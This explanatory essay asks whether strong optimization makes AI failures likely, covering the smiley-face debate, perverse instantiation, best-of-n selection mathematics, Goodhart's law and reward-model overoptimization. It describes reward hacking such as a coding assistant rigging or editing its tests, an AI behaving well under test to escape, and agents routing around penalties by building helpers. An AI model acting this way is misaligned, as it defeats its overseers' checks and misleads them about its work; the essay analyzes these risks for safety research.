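# Does strong optimization turn possible AI failures into expected ones?

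## How does a conceivable AI failure differ from an expected one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. Much of its early literature consists of stories in which a powerful system receives a harmless-sounding goal and achieves it in a disastrous way. Critics say these stories show only that such disasters are possible, while defenders say that the way developers build AI systems makes some of them likely. One of the oldest examples in the dispute, from 2001, concerns smiling faces.

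### The smiling-faces exchange

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) looked for a way to live safely with machines far more intelligent than people. He did not trust written laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He proposed to give the machines values instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard recognized that a machine that maximized a single number, such as average human happiness, might learn behavior that killed unhappy people.

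Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. In his example, engineers train a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts) to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If the network also counts a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, a superintelligence with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, since smaller faces leave room for more of them. Nothing would look wrong during development, because a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people. The failure would appear once the AI had the technology to make smiley faces in bulk.

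In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) found this contradictory. The AI in the story is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, which even the simple neural networks of the time could learn to do.

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that intelligence was irrelevant. Programmers correct a young AI on the cases that come up, and molecular smileys do not come up, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, then separated two abilities that he thought Hibbard had conflated. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program need only check whether the pixels differ. Sorting new pictures by the concept the teacher had in mind is much harder, because many concepts fit the same examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536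 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Any feasible set of labelled pictures is consistent with an enormous number of those divisions, including some in which the molecular smiley is a smile. Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect concept of a smile would not fix the plan, because the AI could mass-produce human faces with a fixed grin.

Hibbard replied under the same heading that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples that fail trivially.

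Later evidence has favored Hibbard on the question of recognition. When asked whether molecular smiley faces would make anyone happy, a present-day language model answers that they would not. His proposal was also richer than "make people smile", the version that later writers usually attack. But Yudkowsky was worried about what the system would work to bring about, and a system can correctly identify what people mean without using that information to choose its actions.

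### What such a story proves

By itself, the story shows only that some conceivable system could follow Hibbard's plan, do well by its own measure and do horribly by ours. Two stronger claims are easy to mistake for this one. The first is that this failure is likely if we draw a design at random from all the designs that fit the specification. The second is that it is likely given how engineers actually build systems.

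A conceivable failure can be very unlikely or almost certain, depending on how developers arrive at a program. Suppose that a million different programs pass every test a developer has written, and that ten of them are disastrous. Disaster is then possible, and a random draw would produce it one time in 100,000. But developers do not draw at random, and if their method favors those ten, disaster may be close to certain. Conversely, if 999,990 of the programs were disastrous, a method that reliably selected one of the other ten would avoid disaster.

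Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts gives a probability only if we add a claim about how the AI chooses among them, such as that it draws one at random. He acknowledges in *Magical Categories* that the training data do not settle which classification the AI will choose, which he calls "a property of how the AI performs induction". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make the same point about goals in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They argue that the goals future systems will have matter much more than whether most possible goals would be dangerous, and that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will all constrain which goals those systems have. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not to prove them or show that they are very probable.

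The slide from "possible" to "expected" is easiest to see in Nick Bostrom's examples of "perverse instantiation" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In each, an AI achieves exactly the goal it has, by means that its programmers would abhor. John Danaher, a law lecturer, discussed them that year in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. They forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They ask it to make people happy, and it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that the AI may understand that this isn't what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant.

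In Danaher's retelling, one *could* make everyone smile by paralysis, the AI *may* decide that jokes are a laborious method, and paralysis *is* much more efficient. By the end the reader expects the paralysis, though only the remark about efficiency has been added since "could". That remark makes paralysis the expected outcome only for a system that considers every means to its goal, ranks them by efficiency and has no other concern. If real systems are like that, the failure is to be expected; otherwise it remains a possibility.

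The smiley-face chapter shifts from possibility to prediction in the same way, as the passages Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* show. Yudkowsky first asks whether the galaxy would end up tiled. He then writes that a superhuman AI "may be able to" do it, and in the next sentence the AI "produces catastrophic results". Yudkowsky did recognize the general mistake. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he calls it the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to conclude that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a powerful AI could build them. Still, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the habit ran through the whole literature. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, granted that the arguments had some logical foundation but complained that people discuss worst cases as if they had been shown to be likely.

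A badly designed AI may also simply not work, a possibility the stories tend to leave out. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post by Katja Grace for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares such an AI to a satellite navigation device. If you type in the wrong address, the device competently guides you to the wrong place, but if you cross the wires inside it, it will probably do nothing. Perverse instantiation requires a mistake like the wrong address in a machine that otherwise works very well. How often real mistakes are of this kind is an engineering question that thought experiments can't answer.

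### A missing standard, and the defenders' reply

Danaher ended his discussion of these scenarios undecided, writing for the IEET that outlandish possibilities might become probable once an advanced AI exists, and "then again, maybe not". A year later, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he criticised Bostrom's response to the suggestion that engineers could test an AI for safety before releasing it. Bostrom had answered that an unfriendly AI might behave well under test in order to get out. Danaher compared this answer to sceptical theism, which holds that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. In both debates, the mere possibility that a superior mind has hidden reasons cancels the ordinary evidence.

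Danaher saw in this "an absurdly low modal standard", where "modal" refers to what is possible or probable. By this standard, merely possible scenarios matter greatly in practice once the agent in them is powerful enough. He did not conclude that the scenarios are false, and he pointed out that the same reasoning might equally mean Bostrom is not worried enough, since people know little about how a superintelligence would reason or how probable any of its options are. He asked what the standard should be and left the question to the participants.

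The best argument that strong optimization turns possible failures into expected ones comes from Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*. He argues that a system looking for the best solution takes the highest-scoring one instead of picking at random among the acceptable ones. The highest-scoring solution tends to be extreme, because maximizing one quantity pushes the quantities left out of the score to their limits. A solution that a random draw would almost never turn up can therefore be the one to expect.

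Some doubt that trained systems are optimizers of this sort. Goertzel, for example, objects that the dangers of reward-maximizing AI are not dangers of AI in general. Others, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel, object that a process that selects strongly for high scores also selects strongly for good behavior.

### How developers build a coding assistant

Both doubts concern how AI systems are made, and discussing them requires some vocabulary from machine learning. Suppose a company wants an AI assistant for programmers.

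The company wants code that does what the user asked for and has no hidden faults. This is its *true objective*. No computer can measure that directly, so the company uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the share of automatic tests that the code passes. Code can do well on the proxy without meeting the true objective. For example, the assistant might write a program that recognizes the tests, returns the expected answers and fails on everything else.

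The assistant is a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In this case, it observes a request and some files, and it writes text. The rule is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For any input, the network assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce good code one time and bad code the next.

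Developers set the parameters by *gradient descent*. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a number, the loss, that is larger the worse the outputs are. It then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss in each parameter, and η for the step size. The program repeats this step many times, changing the current network slightly each time. It never compares all possible networks to pick the best one.

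The first stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing that includes public code. The resulting *base model* can continue a program in many of the ways human programmers would, both clever and careless. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded outputs more probable. Bales and colleagues explain that the designer doesn't specify how to carry out the task and only gives feedback on the result.

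For code, the reward can be based on whether the code passes tests. Clarity and helpfulness are harder to score, so developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. That prediction is then the proxy.

A company can also select without further training. In *best-of-n sampling*, software draws n answers from the model, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no selection when n = 1, and selection becomes stronger as n grows.

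Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both shift the assistant's behavior away from that of the base model. Researchers measure the shift with the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). If π₀(x) is the probability that the base model produces output x, and π(x) the probability after optimization, then

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) ln [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over all outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability (π) to the old (π₀), weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping π and π₀ generally gives a different number.

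Suppose that on some difficult task the base model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and rigs the tests the other 1%. If training raises the rigging to 2%, the divergence is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.004 nats. If the assistant comes to rig the tests half the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. If it always rigs them, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The measure doesn't depend on whether a change is for the better. If the base model had rigged the tests 99% of the time, an assistant that became entirely honest would also have moved 4.61 nats. Because the formula uses logarithms, distance grows slowly with rarity. Making a one-in-a-million output certain takes 13.8 nats, so a failure ten thousand times rarer than the rigged test is only three times as far away.

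## Why does choosing the best of many options make rare failures common?

Suppose that one in every 10,000 answers from the coding assistant's base model is a failure, and that the proxy gives this failure a higher score than any other answer. A company that draws a single answer gets the failure one time in 10,000. A company that draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets it whenever it turns up anywhere in the batch. If p is the chance that one draw is the failure, then n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

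P(failure selected) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 draws the chance is about 9.5%, with 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is 99.995%. The chance rises only because the company is comparing more answers. The model is the same, and each answer is as likely to be good as before.

If the same failure has the lowest score instead of the highest, best-of-n sampling returns it only if every draw is a failure, which has probability p^n. Two draws cut the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. If the failure outscores most answers but 1% of answers are good ones that score higher, a moderate number of draws makes the failure more likely and a large number makes it very unlikely.

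| Draws (n) | Failure scores highest | 1% of answers are good and outscore it | Failure scores lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.37% | effectively 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0004% | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can help at first but do harm as the number of draws grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible answers. The proxy ranks the three common answers correctly, and the best of them, worth 0.9, comes up 16% of the time. But the proxy ranks two rare answers above it. One is worth 0.4, and the other, which scores highest of all, is worth 0.1 and comes up 0.5% of the time. A single draw is worth 0.31 on average. With eight draws, the highest-scoring answer is worth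 0.68 on average, so a developer who stopped testing there would conclude that the proxy worked well. The average then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and approaches 0.1 as the number of draws increases further.

### Three conditions

Under the formula, a failure is likely only if it is among the options searched, outscores the acceptable options, and is common enough to turn up in the search. If p is zero, the chance is zero however large n is. If enough acceptable answers score higher, more draws make the failure less likely. If n is much smaller than 1/p, the chance is only about n × p. A company needs about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of finding the failure, which is 30,000 draws for a one-in-10,000 failure and three trillion for a one-in-a-trillion failure.

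A language model can produce almost any failure that consists of text. As Wahi points out, it normally gives every finite sequence of text some probability, however small, so the practical limit is how many samples anyone will draw. Reinforcement learning can reach initially rarer outputs than sampling from a fixed model can, because earlier rewards change the model that produces later attempts.

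The scorer determines whether failures outscore acceptable answers. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested two scorers on the same answers in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They sampled 256 responses from a small open model to each of 714 prompts, most of which were harmful requests. A safety filter removed the responses it judged unsafe, a reward model picked the best of the rest, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. The rate of unsafe choices was 9.1% with a single candidate. With 256 candidates, it rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under the other. Only the reward model differed, so the ranking alone determined whether more selection made the system more or less safe.

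In practice the scores of good and bad answers overlap, so a bad answer can win even if bad answers score lower on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe ones that passed had a lower average score than the safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but the random error in their scores was five times as large. A single accepted candidate was unsafe 2.3% of the time, while the highest-scoring of 8,192 candidates was unsafe 99.96% of the time. With that many candidates, the highest unsafe score almost always exceeded the highest safe one because the unsafe scores varied more.

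Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the balance tips. If scores follow bell curves with averages μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, and if correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

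If correct answers score 2 points higher on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000 draws. If the scores of wrong answers vary less than those of correct answers, the wrong answers never catch up. When Yano and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with six well-regarded reward models, correct answers had the higher average and wrong answers often had the larger spread. Ordinary mistakes can therefore meet the condition with real reward models, though many of the problems showed no decline.

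A test on coding agents found no such effect. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that worked through 89 command-line tasks while a second model chose each step from four or eight candidates. A judge model examined all 2,300 successful attempts for reward hacking, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution, and flagged 17. It flagged 0.9% of successes without selection and 0.7% with it (nine cases with four candidates and four with eight). If the second model had consistently ranked hacks above honest steps, choosing from eight candidates should have raised the rate to roughly 7%. The second model rated each step against the task's requirements, and hacks evidently did not score well.

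### Amplification without an adversary

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the general point in a 2018 post, *Optimization Amplifies*. A number drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives about 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from the mean in either direction, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The largest of 1,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 3% of the time, the largest of 100,000 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always.

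Garrabrant's other example concerns small errors in the target. Someone draws ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. Because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is, the highest number wins 51% of the time and the lowest 49%. If the target is 0.501, the percentages swap, but it would take a great many trials to notice the change. With 1,000 numbers, the highest wins 93% of the time when the target is 0.499 and only 7% of the time when it is 0.501. With 10,000 numbers, the lower target gives a result near 1 and the higher target a result near 0, with about one exception in a billion. A difference of 0.002 in the target hardly matters under weak selection but reverses the result under strong selection.

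Checking a proxy on ordinary outputs can miss this problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyzes a scorer that rates good outputs correctly but overrates bad ones, which the base model produces with a small probability ε. The scorer's average squared error is therefore proportional to ε. If ε is one in 10,000 and the scorer gives bad outputs +1 when they are worth −1, the error is only 0.0004. Correcting the scorer with samples from the base model takes on the order of 1/ε times as many human labels as the best sampling method.

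Security engineers assume that an attacker will look for the rare input that breaks a system. Garrabrant makes the broader claim that any optimization distorts small probabilities, even when nothing in the process is trying to cause harm, as when someone takes the largest of a million numbers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports the same problem in a search for new mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, sometimes found loopholes in the checking program instead of genuine solutions. For example, a checker that tests whether a function is positive at a list of points can pass a function that is negative between them.

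Amplification has a limit, because a search cannot select a failure that doesn't exist. A puzzle at the start of Garrabrant's post illustrates this. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody had found a number above 1 for which this was also true in base 6, and a rough estimate of the odds suggested that there was none. A reader of the post correctly objected that if no such number exists, a superintelligence won't change that. In the selection formula, p is the share of options that are failures. A developer's doubt about whether any failure exists is a different probability, and searching harder does not increase it. If a developer is justifiably 99.99% sure that no high-scoring failure exists, the risk of selecting one is at most 0.01%, however strong the search is.

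### Why would the highest-scoring solution be a bad one?

So far, we have assumed that the failure scores highly. With "edge instantiation", Yudkowsky tries to explain why bad solutions should often have the highest scores, building on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he writes, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

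This happens because variables compete. Suppose a programming team has 100 hours to divide between passing tests and making the code readable, and only the tests count toward the score. If every extra hour on the tests raises the score, the highest-scoring plan spends all 100 hours on them and none on readability. If the code passes every test after 60 hours, how the team spends the other 40 doesn't affect the score. And if readable code were easier to get through the tests, a team maximizing the score would make the code readable. Russell's "often" is therefore important. An unmeasured quantity goes to a harmful extreme when sacrificing it increases the measured one, even slightly.

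The smiling-faces example has this structure, with the size of each face as the unmeasured quantity. Yudkowsky states two assumptions behind his claim that such cases are systematic. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable system can pursue almost any goal, so capability alone doesn't make a system do what people meant. The second is that human values are too complicated to write down in full. If programmers could write them down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be extreme but also good.

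He calls the problem "hypothesized", which is fair. Russell's mechanism is easy to demonstrate in a model with a fixed budget, but whether developers' actual goals leave out something vital, and whether sacrificing it would raise the score, are empirical questions whose answers differ from one task to another.

### The cauldron and its patches

The usual illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up flooding the workshop. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) treats the broom as a program that predicts the score of each available action and carries out one that scores near the top.

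In the simplest version Yudkowsky considers, the score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than the four Mickey wanted. The programmers respond by forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent builds other agents, which takes less than 50 kilograms, and they flood the workshop. The programmers then change the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't, so that extra water earns nothing. But the agent maximizes its *expected* score, which is now the probability that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might leak, or one of the machines might break down. If having many machines pour water raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the agent will choose to use many machines.

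Given those numbers, the agent chooses the extra machines because 0.9999 is greater than 0.999. This choice also depends on a flood not lowering the agent's score. The extra machines gain only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.01 for a wet floor would make the agent stop at four buckets. The programmers can add that penalty once they have thought of the flood, and the dispute is about whether they can think of enough such problems.

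Yudkowsky expects that they cannot, because of a pattern described in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to found. In the article's example, an AI's goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover. When the programmers penalize giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the programmers penalize each of these, the AI goes back to helping people take out the garbage, until it is capable enough to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

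*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that an AI attempts a forbidden behavior because it scores well, and very similar behavior probably scores well too. If fifty disastrous plans score above the best acceptable plan, forbidding the top one leaves forty-nine. The AI will choose an acceptable plan only once the programmers have excluded all fifty.

Arbital limits the pattern to cases where an AI searches for ways to achieve a goal, people cannot specify that goal exactly, and the domain is too complicated for them to list the alternatives. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who wants to keep an agent off the center square can check every other square. Chess has far too many positions for that, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't need to keep patching a chess program's goal. The article's real-world evidence is that people and companies often respond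 to a new law by doing something that barely complies with it. This shows that the pattern occurs in people and companies, but it is little evidence of how often it would occur in an AI.

The researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a system which maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed", so he did not expect sensible developers to build one. Yudkowsky thought their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected them to do so even in designs meant to avoid it, such as Christiano's proposal for agents that act on human approval.

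### Aiming for good enough

If maximizing causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to ask for less. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* begins by doubting that Russell's remark holds for modest targets. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, but one that wants exactly 15 could apparently just run the factory efficiently. The post then gives this AI a score of −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, and works out what it should expect:

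E[−(w − 15)²] = −Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

An AI that makes 15 widgets on average can do no better on the second term. It can still improve its score by reducing the first term, the variance, which measures how much output fluctuates around its average. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interfere. Although the target is ordinary, a variance close to zero would be unusual. As with the cauldron, this incentive follows from the score as written and would change if the score included the cost of those measures.

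A weaker design is a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that meets a threshold, such as an expected score of at least 0.999, and gives no preference to plans that score higher. Yudkowsky objects that flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, so nothing rules it out, and that some other part of the system may still rank the plans. For example, if the component that proposes plans minimizes the disk space it uses, and the flooding plan happens to take up the least, the satisficer will receive that plan first and accept it. A satisficer might also meet its threshold by building a second agent that maximizes.

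The first objection shows only that a flood is possible. If the satisficer picks at random from the plans that pass, the chance of a flood is the share of those plans that involve one, which might be tiny. To show that a flood is likely, Yudkowsky needs a component that maximizes something and scores a harmful plan highest. He thinks advanced systems will very easily end up with such a component, but he offers no proof, and his example does not explain why a program that saves disk space would choose a flood over four buckets.

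## When does optimizing an imperfect measure make the real result worse?

A measure can be imperfect and still be worth maximizing. A university that admits the applicants with the best exam results will probably get better students than one that admits applicants at random, even though exams measure ability poorly. The usual warning against relying on such measures is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This could mean that pushing the measure higher brings smaller real gains, no further gain, or harm. Only harm would turn a possible failure into an expected one, and an imperfect measure alone is not enough to cause it.

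### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The regressional effect comes from noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafted players on height alone would get better players than by drafting at random, but not the best ones. The extremal effect appears when selection reaches conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to wind damage.

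In the causal effect, optimizing changes the relationship between the measure and the real result. If a company fills a windy area with windmills, they may slow the wind that made the site attractive. A coding assistant that edits its own tests is another example, because it changes the score without changing the quality of the code. The adversarial effect involves other people with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

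Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental, since it occurs with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, denies that it is a case of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal effect as harder to anticipate, because the system's behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

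### Ordinary noise

Suppose that each option's proxy score is its true value X plus an error Z, that both follow bell curves, and that they are independent. Independence here means that the scorer is no more likely to overrate a bad option than a good one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if an option scores above the average, its expected true value is also above the average, by

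true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Half the gain in score is real if the two variances are equal, and a tenth is real if the errors have nine times the variance of the true values. This fraction stays the same however high the score goes, so the expected true value keeps rising with the score. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 4.6 above average, and its true value is about 2.3 above average. For the best-scoring of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. A company that expected the true values to match the scores would be disappointed each time, but it would still do best to choose the option with the highest score.

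*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that Goodhart's law does hold here in the sense that the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero among the very highest scorers. The score becomes worse at telling the top options apart, but they are still the best ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign".

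Gao and colleagues did see the true score fall in their own experiments on language models. They concluded that either the errors violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect caused the fall.

### Rare but enormous errors

The bell-curve assumption can fail. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. But if they have a combined fortune of two billion dollars, probably one is a billionaire and the other has an ordinary bank balance. Fortunes are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of exceeding an amount falls more slowly than any exponential as the amount grows. Heights are light-tailed. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error on an option of ordinary value.

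El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze such a case, in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options first rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, because most errors are small and the score screens out poor options. It then falls back towards 0.5 as the highest scores increasingly result from rare, huge errors.

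*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what this means for language models trained on a reward model. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the trained policy moves away from the base model, because they hope a policy close to the base model can't exploit the reward model's errors much. The paper proves that this is true for only some errors.

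If the errors are independent of true value and light-tailed, as with a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. When true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base model can't have much higher true value, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

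The proof takes all the outputs whose error exceeds some very large number t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a fixed number c. Each of them adds more than t to the reward, so the average rises by at least about c. If P is the probability that the base model gave to these outputs, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P]

As t grows, the first factor shrinks. With a heavy tail, P is not very small, so the logarithm grows too slowly to offset that, and the number of nats required approaches zero. The table shows how many nats it takes to add at least 10 to the average error this way.

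| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Power law (P = 1/t³) | Exponential (P = e^−t) | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | about 5 million |

In the bottom power-law case, the model behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000 and once produces an answer that scores far higher than it deserves. The KL divergence from the original model is less than a tenth of the 0.004 nats needed to raise test-rigging from 1% to 2% in the earlier example.

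Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but "catastrophic" overstates the result. The true value stays at the level of the base model, so the training is wasted but not disastrous. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and which policy a developer gets depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too.

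Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models, one based on Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) and the other called Starling (7 billion). Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of Pythia's scores and of Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked like bell curves, while the distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues then used a search program to find text that Starling would score very highly. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while diverging from the original model by 13 nats.

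This is decent evidence that these two models are light-tailed. Both are small by current standards, though, and no search can cover every possible text, so the search could have missed a rare, enormous error. Developers can also prevent enormous scores by capping the reward. The coding assistant's proxy, the share of tests passed, is already capped at 100%.

A cap on the score does not limit how bad an answer can be. If a program passes every test and then deletes the user's files, the scorer's error is as large as the damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that, in general, when the measure is bounded but the true value can be extremely low, the tail of very low values produces a matching tail of large errors. The error therefore depends on the true value and is largest where that value is lowest.

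### Errors that depend on quality

Whether the errors depend on quality affects the result more than the shape of their tail does. Strong selection can push the average true value below that of a random draw only if errors depend on quality, because otherwise a good option always has at least as good a chance as a bad one of reaching any given score. Even when errors are independent of quality, strong selection can lose everything that milder selection had gained, as in the power-law case.

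Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence, and they show how little it takes to upset the favorable theorem. In their example, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds a random error with standard deviation 2 to options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and rates all the others perfectly. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Still, a very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an outstanding one, so true value stops rising. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way the gain is limited.)

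A small change to this example makes strong optimization harmful. Suppose the scorer is noisy only about bad options, those with true values between −2 and −1. Options that score above 1 are still good, with an average true value of about 1.3. Options that score above 4, roughly one in 1,800, have an average true value of about −1, which is worse than a random draw. The simulation by Wachi and colleagues worked the same way, with unsafe answers getting lower but much more variable scores than safe ones.

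El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimizing an imperfect measure can make the real result worse without limit. In their worst case, the measure's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse options. Stricter selection on the measure then leads to worse and worse options.

Dependence between true value and error does not always make selection harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two follow a joint bell curve and true value has the larger variance, selection keeps raising true value whatever their correlation. They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed, large errors go with low true values, and selection drives true value down to its minimum. The construction proves that this can happen, but it doesn't establish how often real proxies have this structure.

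El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a somewhat more realistic system, a program that recommends content to users whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. The developer chooses among 100,000 versions of the program, using a measure of user satisfaction that is correct except that it underestimates this drift. The measure has a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The best version has an actual satisfaction score of 56,539, but the version that the measure ranks first has a score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommenders. But it does show that a measure can correlate highly with the real result across all the options and still rank first an option that is far worse than the best.

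### Leaving something out

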